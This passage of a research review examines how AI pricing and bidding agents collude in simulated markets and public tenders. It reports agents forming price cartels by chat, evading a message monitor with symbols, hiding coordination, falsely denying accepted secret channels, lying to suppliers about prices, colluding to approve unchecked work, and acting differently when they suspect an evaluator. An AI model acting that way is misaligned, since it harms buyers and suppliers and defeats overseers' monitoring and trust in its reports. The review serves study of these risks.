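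Agents given the text about winning bid approximately the full value and earned an average profit of 0.6% of *v* each. Those given the text about payments often bid well below the value and earned 11.5% of *v* each. One agent wins every round, so their combined profit is the difference between the item's value and the price the seller receives. The seller therefore got about 99% of the value with the text about winning and about 77% with the text about payments.

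In a tender, the bidders are selling, so the lowest price wins, full competition drives the price down towards the cost of the work, and collusion raises it. Suppose a contract would cost either of two firms £1m to deliver. If their combined profit were the same percentage of this cost, the buyer would pay about £1.23m with agents that had the payment text and £1.01m with agents that had the text about winning. The overcharge in a tender could also be larger, because a bid to buy something can't fall below zero, while a price has no upper limit unless the buyer sets a maximum or is willing to cancel.

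Firms could give similar instructions to an agent that prices tender bids. A bid manager who wants the contract will probably tell the agent that a lower price is more likely to win. A finance director who worries about margins may remind it that a higher price earns more if the firm wins. Both instructions are lawful, and neither person needs to know what the rival's agent has been told.

The experiment was small and used an old model, and the GPT-5.2 rerun covered only the pricing market. Real bidders also have different costs and don't know one another's, which makes it harder for an agent to work out what price a rival would accept.

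### Agents that differ

Two identical agents are an easy case for tacit collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same demand formula but varied the agents. The main model was a fairly small open model based on DeepSeek-R1. The researchers ran each pairing ten times for up to 1,000 rounds, and repeated some pairings five times with GPT-5-mini. The table shows how far the average price was above the $1.47 benchmark.

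| Pair of agents | DeepSeek | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both value future profit | +22% | +57% |
| One values only the current round | +10% | +36% |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| Both value only the current round | about 0% | −29% |
| Large model and smaller model | +21% | not tested |

The DeepSeek results suggest that differences in goals or information remove more than half of the price increase, but a difference in model size removes almost none. The larger model tended to set a stable high price, and the smaller one gradually followed. Pairing the language model with a Q-learning program left prices only 2% to 8% above the benchmark.

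The GPT-5-mini results are much less reassuring for buyers, because most of the price increase remained. They also look more like poor pricing than collusion. The pair that valued future profit charged $2.31, well above the monopoly price. The demand formula implies that each would earn about 24 per round on Fish and colleagues' scale, hardly more than the 22.3 available under competition, so buyers can evidently overpay a lot without sellers gaining much. The pair that valued only the current round charged $1.05, just above cost, and gave up about nine tenths of the competitive profit.

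Short-sightedness mattered much more here than in Fish and colleagues' experiment, where the third text asked for only a mild preference for earlier profit and made no difference. Keppo and colleagues set the value of future profit to zero, an instruction few firms would give.

When two GPT-5-mini agents that valued future profit were told to avoid collusion, the price fell from $2.31 to $1.04. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may have no incentive to add this instruction and that checking for it would be impractical. In a tender, a price so close to cost would raise the question of whether the winner could afford to finish the job.

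With more sellers, prices were closer to the competitive level, but still further above it than the published figures indicate. Keppo and colleagues report that three, four and five DeepSeek agents charged 36%, 11% and 3% above the benchmark. They used the two-seller benchmark of $1.47 throughout, but the competitive price falls as sellers join. Under the demand formula, it is about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five, which makes the increases about 46%, 23% and 15%. Three agents settled on $2.00, the monopoly price for three sellers, though they may have done so partly because it is a round number. Five agents never reached a stable price within 1,000 rounds, but their customers still paid noticeably more than they would have under full competition.

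### Newer models and competitive prices

Whether prices stay high also depends on how a firm connects the model to the market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, mainly with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Their main market is closer to a lowest-price tender, because the cheapest seller gets all the customers and sellers tied for the lowest price split them. Many older pricing programs end up with prices near cost in this market, but the slower ones need hundreds of thousands of rounds or more.

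In one setup, each agent saw the full record of both firms' recent prices and chose a new price every round. Customers kept only 15% of the possible gains from trade, so the average price was about 85% of the way from cost to the most customers would pay. In another setup, the agents saw only a summary of how their own past prices had performed. Every 25 or 50 rounds, they assigned a probability to each of 21 possible prices, and software used those probabilities to draw the price for each round. Prices fell close to cost, and customers kept 95% of the gains.

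The researchers altered one part of the setup at a time, in a market like Fish and colleagues', to find out which change mattered. Asking for probabilities instead of a price left prices high. Hiding the rival's price and replacing the full record with a summary each roughly halved the increase above the competitive benchmark. Results varied a lot between the five runs of each version, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

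Hiding prices did not always restore competition. In one run of the winner-takes-all market, an agent that could not see its rival's price learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable. The rival kept returning to a high price, the agent priced just below it, and the average price stayed well above cost. Two agents running on GPT-5.6 Terra without extended reasoning charged the maximum in almost every round. These were single runs, but they show that 2026 models can still produce high prices.

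*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) developed a test of how collusively models set prices, and found collusive pricing to varying degrees in a range of models, including Claude and Gemini. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) suggests that mixing different models does not reliably prevent it.

A determined competitor can sometimes bring an agent's high prices down. Bichler and colleagues paired a Gemini agent with a traditional program that adjusts quickly to its rival's prices. The program stayed just below the agent's high price and took 71% of the profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds, the agent lowered its price, and both prices fell to about a third of the way from cost to the maximum.

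### Rare rounds and changing rivals

Most tenders are held far less often than the rounds in these experiments. The DeepSeek pairs that valued future profit needed 195 rounds on average to meet the test for a settled price. That test required the two prices to stay close together for 100 rounds, so the pairs took about 95 rounds to reach a stable price. A buyer that holds a tender every three months would take nearly 24 years to hold 95 tenders.

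Agents that learn slowly can still charge high prices. Some agents started high and came down only because they lost sales, and in a handful of tenders they would have few chances to lose. If two rival bidders' drafting models both suggest a comfortable margin in the first bid, the buyer overpays even though neither model has learned anything about the other.

Rare tenders also weaken the threat of retaliation. By the rule in the first section, two firms can hold a high price if each values profit from the next tender at 50% or more of profit from this one, and three firms can if each values it at 67% or more. Suppose a firm values profit a year from now at 90% of profit today. If the next tender is four years away, the firm values profit from it at about 66%, which is enough for two firms but not quite for three. If there is only a 70% chance that the same two firms will meet again, the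 figure falls to 46%, and undercutting becomes more profitable than holding the high price.

The failed attempt to make agents discount the future shows that language models may not follow this logic. An agent also needs a record of past tenders to recognise a familiar rival. A small builder who opens a new chat for each bid gives the model no such record, so it can hardly punish a rival for bidding low last year. Pricing software that stores every result could supply that record.

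### Quality scores and undercutting

Quality scores make it harder for colluding firms to notice when a rival defects, but they also make undercutting less tempting, because a lower price improves the chance of winning without guaranteeing it.

Fish and colleagues' market resembles such a tender if each firm's market share stands for its chance of winning. A firm that undercuts the monopoly price gains about 7.4 in the first round, from 33.7 to 41.2. If prices then fall to the competitive benchmark for good, it loses about 11.5 in every later round. The high price holds when the firm values next-round profit at no less than

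(41.2 − 33.7) ÷ (41.2 − 22.3) ≈ 0.4

of profit today. In a lowest-price tender with two firms, the figure is 0.5, so collusion is somewhat harder to sustain there. If similar drafting models push all quality scores together, undercutting should become more attractive. Buyers shouldn't rely on this too much, since Bichler and colleagues' agents kept prices high even when the cheapest seller won everything.

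### Sealed bids and published awards

Sealed bidding protects buyers less than it seems to, because the agents in these experiments also set their prices without seeing the rival's current price and learned it only after the round. The protection depends on how much the buyer reveals after the award. A buyer that publishes every bid gives agents the kind of record that kept prices high in Bichler and colleagues' first setup.

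Simpler programs can react to disclosure in the opposite way. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, found that Q-learning bidders in sales auctions bid too low when they saw only their own results, and that disclosing the lowest bid that would have won made them more competitive. This information shows a bidder how much more it needed to offer, so it can correct its bid. The GPT-4 bidders also had this information, but with the payment text they still bid well below the item's value.

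Hiding all award prices would therefore be rash, especially since publication helps expose corruption. Bichler and colleagues suggest that online platforms give pricing agents delayed or summarised data instead of the full record of rivals' prices. A public buyer could similarly publish the winner and its price immediately and the losing prices some months later, while letting auditors see everything from the start. New firms could still learn what contracts are worth, but agents would find it harder to follow a particular rival from one tender to the next.

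Framework agreements look like the part of public purchasing most exposed to high prices reached without agreement. Suppose a council admits four firms to a four-year agreement for road repairs and asks them to quote for a new job every week. The same four firms would compete in about 200 rounds, with no new entrants. Price would decide most jobs because the council has already checked the firms' quality, and the council may tell the losers the winning price after each job. In a similar situation, four DeepSeek agents charged about 23% more than the competitive price, although their prices took over 500 rounds to settle.

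The council could admit new firms every year, so that a bidder outside the existing pattern of high bids can undercut it. It could also combine the weekly jobs into a few large orders. A firm would then gain more by winning the current order at a low price, and its rivals would have fewer chances to retaliate. But very large orders would shut out small builders, so the council would need to keep some jobs small enough for them.

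## Seller agents that can talk to one another

Pricing agents that can exchange messages can agree on a price directly, while those that see only each other's past prices need many rounds to settle on a high one. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an article by the developer of the Claude models, describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost each try to maximise their own profit. With a private channel, the agents had agreed on explicit price floors by round 3. Keppo and colleagues' pairs of DeepSeek agents, which could not talk, took about 95 rounds to reach a stable price.

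The comparison is rough because the games and models differ. But with quarterly tenders, three rounds take only six months, so infrequent tenders protect buyers much less against bidders that can talk than against tacit collusion.

### Five sellers with a message channel

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared sellers who could message one another with sellers who could not. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post prices. Five sellers, each with a cost of $80 per lot of metal, faced five buyers who each valued a lot at $100. In each of 30 rounds, software matched the highest offers with the lowest asking prices, and a pair traded at the midpoint if the buyer offered at least what the seller asked. The agents in the main version ran on GPT-4.1. Sellers who could communicate were allowed one message to the other sellers per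 round, and the instructions did not suggest what to say.

The researchers measured collusion partly by having a smaller model score each seller's private reasoning from 1 (no coordination) to 4 (high coordination). They excluded the sellers' messages from this score to see whether intent to collude appeared in the reasoning alone. They also tracked prices, profits and how closely the sellers' asking prices matched.

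| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, with an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers that could talk to one another showed significantly more coordination in their reasoning, and their asking prices were higher and grew more alike. Whether buyers paid more is less certain, because the difference is only $2.81 and the margins of error overlap. The study's competitive benchmark is $90, but with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, any price between $80 and $100 would clear the market, so an average price of $90.52 is not in itself evidence of collusion.

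The sellers who could talk also earned less. Dividing profit by the margin per lot suggests they sold roughly 43 of a possible 150 lots, compared with 79 for the silent sellers, because buyers often refused their prices. A buyer who needs a bridge can't refuse as easily, so bidders in a tender would probably lose fewer sales by holding out for a high price.

Pressure from management had a much larger effect than the communication channel. In a message, a fictional chief executive told sellers that management tracked the average price of their trades and would decommission agents that failed to maintain healthy margins. Trades then averaged $96.26. Some of this effect may not be collusion, since a seller judged on its average price has a reason to ask for more whatever its rivals do.

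In the oversight condition, the researchers warned sellers that the exchange was monitoring their messages, and another model scored the messages for collusion. After a top score, sellers could send only five characters at a time. The average price fell to $86.24, although some sellers kept sending symbols such as a downward arrow. One seller planned to appear open to sharing information "without signaling collusion or price fixing". When the chief executive's message was also present, oversight barely changed the price.

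### A price floor agreed by chat

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, used an auction that is closer to a tender because the agents submitted sealed prices. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds. They could see past trades but not their rivals' current prices, and they could use a chat that the instructions compared to WhatsApp.

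Models from every major developer used the chat to form cartels. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote, "Fellow sellers, let's establish a high price floor from the start." Grok 4 proposed that sellers take turns at the highest offer, which is the rotation that human cartels use in tenders. OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the 13 models tested, read the logs and gave each game an "illegality score" out of 10. The share of games scoring 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. These scores measure how blatant the collusion was, not how much it cost buyers.

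The setup encouraged this behaviour. The agents' only goal was to maximise cumulative profit, and the instructions described each agent as solely an "execution algorithm", with another system handling risk checks. An agent told that another system checks the rules has less reason to apply them itself. Real firms could easily give the same impression, for instance by telling a pricing agent that the legal department reviews every bid.

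In games where sellers could not message each other, some made deals with individual buyers instead. Claude Opus 4 repeatedly asked 40 while its partner offered 64, so the two were sure to trade at the midpoint, 52. This worked because the game set the price halfway between the ask and the offer, which tenders don't do. The nearest equivalent in a tender would be a private deal between a bidder's agent and the buyer's agent, which is closer to corruption than to bid rigging.

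### An offer of secret tools

In both auctions, the agents had a communication channel from the start. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether models would choose to have one. In two four-player games, a card game of bluffing and a game of harvesting a shared resource, they offered an agent either a secret channel to one other player or secret strategic hints for the pair. They told the agent that the tool was unfair to the others, and the agent could decline without penalty.

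Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, though they often recognised that the conduct was wrong. GPT-4.1, for example, frequently acknowledged the unfairness but accepted anyway for the strategic benefit. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused, but they often accepted when the offer left out the language about unfairness, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then took the channel every time. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also accepted every neutrally worded channel when the prompt did not mention an evaluator.

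Card games are very different from pricing, but the effect of wording matters for tenders because nobody will offer a bidder's agent a channel labelled "unfair". The agent is more likely to get an ordinary email about a possible subcontract.

Zeng and Rudzicz also asked the newer models whether they had accepted a tool. When the observer could check the record, none denied accepting the channel. When the observer could see only the agent's own report, Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time, the two OpenAI models sometimes did, and Opus 5 never did. Some tenders require bidders to declare that they set their prices independently. A firm that relies on its agent's report could sign a false declaration in good faith, so it needs to check the agent's messages.

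### Cartels among vending machines

Agents have more freedom in *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems on long business tasks. Each agent gets $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another.

Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes a July game between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. They bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. The agents could complain to a "management" mailbox, but management never intervened. According to TechFeed, Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus with $7,000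 and Kimi with $3,200.

An agreement therefore does not remove the temptation to undercut. A buyer may benefit when a cartel breaks down this way, but Andon Labs' results suggest that many models are willing to form one in the first place. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) report these results for four Claude models:

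| Model | Simulation | Price cartels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Internal business simulations | 4 of 12 runs |
| Claude Fable 5 | Internal business simulations | 9 of 12 runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | Arena | 6 of 6 games |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Arena | None in 4 games |

The samples are small enough that a gap as large as 9 against 4 would appear about one time in ten even if Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were equally prone to form cartels. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, though Andon Labs found that a larger share of Fable 5's emails concerned coordination too. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then pursued it as "market stabilization".

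The newest results are better. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, and neither GPT-6 Sol nor Grok 4.7 colluded. But all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 once took the prices it had paid its previous distributor, reduced them by about 21%, and quoted them to a new supplier as the real ones. A bidder's agent could deceive subcontractors in the same way when negotiating with them.

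Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported fewer cartels than with earlier models, but the next releases formed more. A firm would therefore need to retest its pricing agent after every model update.

### What a message changes

Two bidders that want to rig a series of tenders have to settle who wins each one and at what price. Agents that see only past awards would struggle to work this out by trial and error. If they can message each other, they need only one proposal and one reply. A firm that bids low because it urgently needs work can also tell its rival why, which may prevent a price war.

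But the same messages also put the firms at legal risk. Competition law may not cover agents that merely adjust to each other's prices, but if one agent proposes a price floor and a rival accepts it, that is an agreement. Arguing that only its software had agreed would probably not help a firm much. The procurement tribunal in Lower Saxony held a bidder responsible for what ChatGPT had missed. That was not a competition case, but the reasoning seems even stronger for an agent that the firm authorised to negotiate.

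Agents also tend to leave better evidence than people do. Human cartel members can meet in private, while agents' messages pass through software that can store them, sometimes with the reasoning behind them. A firm that reviews its logs may catch an agreement early and, in many countries, avoid or reduce a fine by being the first to report it. But somebody has to keep the logs, and the arrows in Agrawal and colleagues' auction show that agents can make their messages harder to read.

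A new instruction may not be enough to end an agreement between agents. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that had learned to approve each other's work without checking it. They often continued even after being told that this was no longer rewarded. When one agent was replaced, the other kept approving unchecked work, and if the reward was still in place, the new pair began colluding too. Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion every time. The experiment did not involve prices, but a firm that discovers a cartel should probably save its agent's notes as evidence and then restart the agent without them.

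### Where rival bidders already talk

Rival bidders often have lawful reasons to contact each other. Two builders, A and B, competing for a hospital contract may ask each other for quotes because A owns cranes and B employs electricians. If B offers to do A's electrical work for £300,000, A learns something about B's costs. A subcontract can also reward a firm for losing. In the first section's example of bid rigging, the buyer overpays A by £300,000, and A could pass £150,000 of that to B by overpaying for the electrical work.

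Joint bids require even more openness. Firms planning one, like the partnership led by Samsic Italia in Umbria, have to discuss prices and capacity. If the talks fail and the firms bid separately, each one's agent may still have the other's figures in its notes.

Tender portals offer a less obvious channel, because they commonly let bidders ask the buyer questions and publish the answers to everyone. An agent could signal a price by asking, for example, whether the buyer's budget would allow bids of about £1.4m. In Anthropic's game, agents without any direct channel matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. Matching alone is weak evidence of collusion, because sellers with identical costs would also match under full competition, but it shows how closely agents follow what rivals publish.

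Banning all contact would hurt small firms that depend on subcontracts and joint bids. A bidder can instead use one agent to negotiate with other firms and another to set its own price, without showing the first the price or the second the negotiations. Buyers could require bidders to disclose their contacts with rivals about the tender and to keep the messages. They could also edit portal questions that mention prices before publishing them.

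### Invented stakes and ruthless instructions

All of this evidence comes from simulations in which nobody loses real money, and some agents have identified them as simulations. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports Andon Labs' finding that the newer Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. A model that recognises a simulation may well collude more readily than it would in a real tender.

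However, a model that suspects a test may also behave better than usual. In Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 always accepted the neutrally worded channel when the prompt did not mention an evaluator and always refused it when the prompt did, even if the evaluator could not see its decision. Opus 5.5's thirty refusals to collude could partly have the same cause. According to the forum study, a real trading agent would also receive a simplified description of the market as text. A bidder's agent may likewise have little more than documents and messages from which to judge whether a contract is real.

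The instructions in these games also encourage ruthless play. Andon Labs tells its agents that it will judge them "solely" on their bank balance. Agrawal and colleagues expected capable models to treat the mere existence of a channel as a suggestion to collude. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise points and survival, GPT-4.1 accepted the secret hints 14% of the time, down from 100%. But it still accepted the secret channel every time, and the eight open models they tested accepted both tools as often as before. Ruthless instructions are also realistic, since a sales director whose bonus depends on margins might write something much like the fictional chief executive's message.

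Firms have a good reason to forbid their agents from colluding explicitly, since an explicit agreement can bring fines and exclusion from future tenders. Keppo and colleagues doubted that firms would tell their agents to avoid tacit collusion, which is profitable and may be lawful. A sentence forbidding any discussion of prices with other bidders may well help, because the larger models accepted Zeng and Rudzicz's offer at most 16% of the time when it raised ethical concerns. The forum study proposes testing such a rule. Because Fable 5 pursued price-fixing after ruling it out itself, a firm should also restrict whom its agent can contact and have a person approve messages to rival bidders.

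## Competitors that bid with the same model

A firm that stops its agent from contacting rivals prevents explicit agreements, but its prices may still be linked to a rival's if both firms get them from the same base model. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026; not the Xu of the résumé experiment) argue that such a link can cost the buyer money even when each firm's own bids look perfectly competitive. The experiments described so far compared prices with a competitive benchmark. That comparison would miss this link because no firm's average price changes.

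### Two prices that move together

Xu and colleagues divide each bid into two parts:

bid = explainable part + unexplained part

The explainable part of a bid follows from things an outside investigator can see, such as the length of the road in a resurfacing tender, the price of asphalt and how expensive the firm usually is. The unexplained part is the rest, such as a private quote from a subcontractor or, if a model set the price, the randomness in its answer. The unexplained parts of different firms' bids are unrelated when the firms compete, but tend to be high or low together when the bids are linked, even though each firm's prices vary just as much as they would under competition.

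Suppose two firms bid for a job, and each firm's price is equally likely to fall anywhere between £1.0m and £1.3m, averaging £1.15m. The buyer accepts the lower price. If the two prices are independent, one firm often bids low when the other bids high, and the lower price averages £1.10m. If the two prices are always identical, the buyer pays £1.15m on average. That is £50,000 more, although neither firm has raised its average price.

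Taking turns has the opposite effect. If one firm bids low exactly when the other bids high, the expected lowest price falls to £1.075m. A cartel that rotates its wins therefore has to raise its prices as well.

### Why one firm's bids reveal nothing

Suppose an investigator has firm A's prices from 1,000 such tenders. Whether A competes honestly or its prices are linked to B's, they are spread evenly between £1.0m and £1.3m, with no pattern from one tender to the next. Any statistic calculated from A's prices, such as their average or spread, therefore has the same probability distribution in both cases. A test of these prices that wrongly flags 5% of honest firms will also flag 5% of linked firms, however many of A's bids it covers.

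A test that compares the unexplained parts of A's bids with those of B's can detect the link. In a simulation, Xu and colleagues' version of this test detected it every time, given enough rounds. Their set of tests that examine one bidder at a time flagged only 2% of perfectly linked bidders, even after 20,000 rounds.

Firms could deliberately link their prices without exchanging messages during the tender. Each would put the tender's public reference number and a shared secret key into the same scrambling function, then adjust its price using the random-looking number that the function returns. Two firms that use the same language model may not need a key to link their prices, because the model may respond similarly to the same tender documents.

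The proof requires the shared influence in each tender to be independent of earlier tenders. If the influence carries over, A's prices will be high for a while and then low for a while, and a test of A's bids alone can detect this. In one simulation where half the shared influence carried over to the next round, the correlation between consecutive bids was 0.40.

The link is also economically weak, because if A knows that the shared influence has pushed both prices up, it can do better by bidding slightly lower and winning. Xu and colleagues show that if each firm keeps responding like this, the link disappears and competition returns. The link can last only if the firms don't notice it or don't act on it. This is plausible for two builders who happen to use the same chatbot, but a deliberate cartel would still need a way to discourage undercutting.

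### Twenty models and sixty agents

To see whether real models produce such a link, Xu and colleagues had 20 models from 19 developers bid in simulated auctions, where the highest bid won. They deployed each model under three different prompts, as if three firms had set it up separately, which gave 60 agents. Each agent bid in 200 rounds at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. They then removed the part of each bid that the order's features could explain and measured the correlation between the remaining parts.

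With the most thorough adjustment, and at a temperature of 0.3, two agents on the same model had an average correlation of +0.053 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.078), compared with +0.0001 for agents on different models. When the adjustment covered only two of the six features, the same-model average was +0.110. An investigator who knows little about a contract will therefore see a stronger link than there is.

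A correlation of 0.053 is small. To apply this to the road tender, suppose the two firms bid the same randomly chosen price in some share of tenders and choose their prices independently in the rest. The correlation between their prices then equals that share.

| Correlation | Source of the figure | Expected lowest price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent firms | £1,100,000 |
| 0.053 | Measured, same base model | £1,102,650 |
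| 0.499 | Xu and colleagues' lower loss estimate | £1,124,950 |
| 0.905 | Xu and colleagues' higher loss estimate | £1,145,250 |
| 1 | Prices always equal | £1,150,000 |

The measured link would cost the buyer about £2,650, or 0.25%. If a weak common influence affected every tender instead, the cost would be closer to £1,500.

Whether the link exists at all is less certain than the headline suggests. With the most thorough adjustment, the interval excluded zero at only one of the five temperatures, 0.3. Results also varied by developer, from +0.17 to −0.05. Many of the models were old or small, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the link could be stronger or weaker in the models that firms use now.

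The paper describes its temperature result inconsistently. The abstract says that the correlation falls steadily as temperature rises, with a p-value of 0.002, so chance alone would rarely produce such a trend. But the list of contributions says the trend is not significant by the usual standard. The two statements seem to refer to different tests. The small p-value comes from all pairs of agents at every temperature, while a test on just the five averages gives a p-value of 0.083. With the most thorough adjustment, the correlation fell from 0.070 at zero temperature to −0.008 at 1.0 and then rose slightly. The correlation probably weakens as temperature rises, but these results give little support for requiring firms to use a particular setting.

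Different models might be more alike in tenders than in this experiment. Xu and colleagues cite a study of forecasting in which the errors of models from different developers had correlations of 0.77 to 0.78. They suggest that forecasts are correlated because each question has a right answer that all good models approach, whereas bidding has no right answer. But a tender price usually starts with a forecast of what the work will cost. If models from several developers underestimate the cost of drainage, their users may all bid too low on the same job.

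### Bidding for blocks on Ethereum

Xu and colleagues then looked for linked bids in live auctions for the right to add the next block to Ethereum, a public ledger of cryptocurrency transactions. Specialised firms called builders assemble the blocks and submit the bids. The highest bid normally wins, and anyone can see the bids. The data cover 77,684 bids from 39 bidders over 24 days.

Many pairs of bidders were already closely linked for ordinary reasons. For example, an operator may lawfully bid under several names, and one used six. Among pairs that had met in at least 1,000 rounds, the top 5% had correlations above 0.909. The researchers removed pairs they could trace to one operator, and in a stricter version they also removed pairs that submitted bids at the same moment. A screen that wrongly flags no more than 5% of the remaining pairs could flag only correlations of at least 0.81,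 or at least 0.50 in the stricter version.

More data would not solve this problem. For 55 pairs with at least 3,000 rounds in common, the researchers increased the number of rounds in the calculation from 100 to 3,000. The correlation that chance alone could produce fell from 0.15 to 0.03, but the observed correlation among the most closely linked pairs fell only from 0.91 to 0.89. The researchers could not establish who was behind every name, so some of these pairs may have been colluding.

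The paper's large loss estimates come from correlations of this size. Five linked bidders would reduce the seller's revenue by 4.6% at a correlation of 0.499 and by 10.6% at 0.905. Two linked bidders would reduce it by only 0.5% and 0.9%. The correlation measured between agents on the same language model is about a ninth of the lower value and a seventeenth of the higher one. Block builders do not run language models, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they connect the two halves of the paper by argument rather than measurement. The Ethereum data are good evidence that correlated bids are a poor sign of collusion, but they don't show that sharing a language model costs sellers 5% or 10% of their revenue.

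Weak correlations are also hard to detect in tendering because there is little data. Two firms would have to bid against each other in nearly 1,400 tenders for an ordinary test to have a 50% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.053. At one tender every three months, that would take over 340 years. A correlation of 0.5 would need only about 16 tenders, or four years.

### A leaning that reinforces itself

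A shared model could also raise the average price. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, analyse two sellers who ask the same model whether to charge a high or a low price. In one of their examples, a seller's profit depends on both prices as follows:

| | Rival charges the high price | Rival charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| Own price high | 3 | 1.5 |
| Own price low | 3.5 | 2 |

The model leans towards the high price in some rounds and the low price in others. It usually recommends the price it leans towards to each seller, but sometimes recommends the other by chance. Cao and Hu call the probability that a recommendation matches the leaning the "output fidelity". The developer periodically retrains the model on the sellers' pooled results, which shifts it towards whichever price earned more.

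If the model leans high half the time and the fidelity is 85%, the sellers get the same recommendation 74.5% of the time. A seller told to charge the high price earns 0.745 × 3 + 0.255 × 1.5 ≈ 2.62 on average, while one told to charge the low price earns 0.745 × 2 + 0.255 × 3.5 ≈ 2.38. Because the high price earns more in the data, retraining strengthens the leaning towards it until the model leans high about 85% of the time.

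At 70% fidelity, the sellers get different recommendations more often, and the seller with the low price takes the other's customers. The averages are 2.37 for the high price and 2.63 for the low one, so retraining moves the model towards low prices. In this example the threshold is about 78.9%. Above it, the model can settle on recommending high prices, but if it starts with a strong enough tendency to recommend low prices, it will still end up recommending them. At 100% fidelity, it always ends up recommending high prices.

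Firms often set the temperature to zero so that the same question gets the same answer. This raises fidelity, which by Cao and Hu's argument can help to keep prices high. They also expect real models to lean towards high prices from the start, because their training data contains so much about business strategy. They cite an experiment in which models cooperated in about 98% of cases when the researchers presented a game as a real business situation, but in only 37% when they presented it as imaginary.

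However, the profit table shows that a seller choosing its own price would earn more with the low price, whatever its rival did. The high price looks better in the pooled data only because a seller who gets that recommendation usually faces a rival who got it too. A seller could discover that the low price earns more by trying it in a few rounds when the model recommended the high one. The argument therefore works only if sellers mostly follow the model's recommendations, which Cao and Hu assume.

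The model also needs to learn from the results, which could take decades. Cao and Hu simulated 1,000 rounds of retraining and report that major developers update their models every 6 to 12 months. At that pace, the first hundred rounds would take at least 50 years. A vendor that adjusted its pricing tool every week would complete a hundred rounds in two years. The vendor would also be more likely than the developer of a general chatbot to know who had won each tender and at what price.

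In June, Cao and Hu (2026) revised the paper, removing the word "collusion" from the abstract and changing the title to *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*. They now stress that anything that weakens the link between the model's leaning and actual prices pushes the market towards competition, whether firms use different AI providers, add noise or follow the advice less closely.

### Why competition law looks for an agreement

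In *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, Jo, Wilson and colleagues (2025) also find in theory that consumers do worse as firms' pricing algorithms become more correlated. They note that whether this is illegal depends on how the firms came to set similar prices.

Competition law generally leaves a firm free to consider its rivals' behaviour when it sets a price. A court can order firms to end an agreement, but it could hardly order a builder to ignore what a competitor charged last year, and an order to "price competitively" would require the court to work out the right price for every job. Iacobucci (2024) explains that US law typically avoids addressing tacit collusion directly and relies on merger control to keep markets from becoming so concentrated that such collusion is easy. An agreement between competitors to rely on a particular pricing algorithm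 is already illegal.

A shared software supplier can provide the missing agreement. Suppose ten hauliers each sign a contract with a supplier that recommends prices. Each contract can be lawful on its own. But if each haulier signs on the understanding that the other nine will follow the same recommendations, the ten contracts together work like a cartel, with the supplier in the middle. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement. It is hard to prove that the hauliers had an understanding with one another and did not each just buy a popular product.

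US courts and officials have disagreed about how much proof is necessary. In March 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told a court that hotel companies "cannot use algorithms to evade antitrust laws" (Jain and Kiran, 2025, *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*). But in the *Gibson* case, a federal appeals court ruled against customers who had sued over hotel pricing software. The hotels did not have to accept the software's recommendations, though they usually did and could have it upload prices automatically. In *Algorithmic Price Fixing*, the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp thinks the Justice Department's approach is correct and the court's "seems quite wrong".

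### The RealPage cases

The largest dispute over shared pricing software concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose programs recommend rents to landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and managers, alleging that the software had let landlords collude to raise rents. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved the settlements in October 2026. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right, according to the official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (Angeion Group). The payment of nearly $360 million shows software suppliers the financial risk, but the settlements do not establish which practices are illegal.

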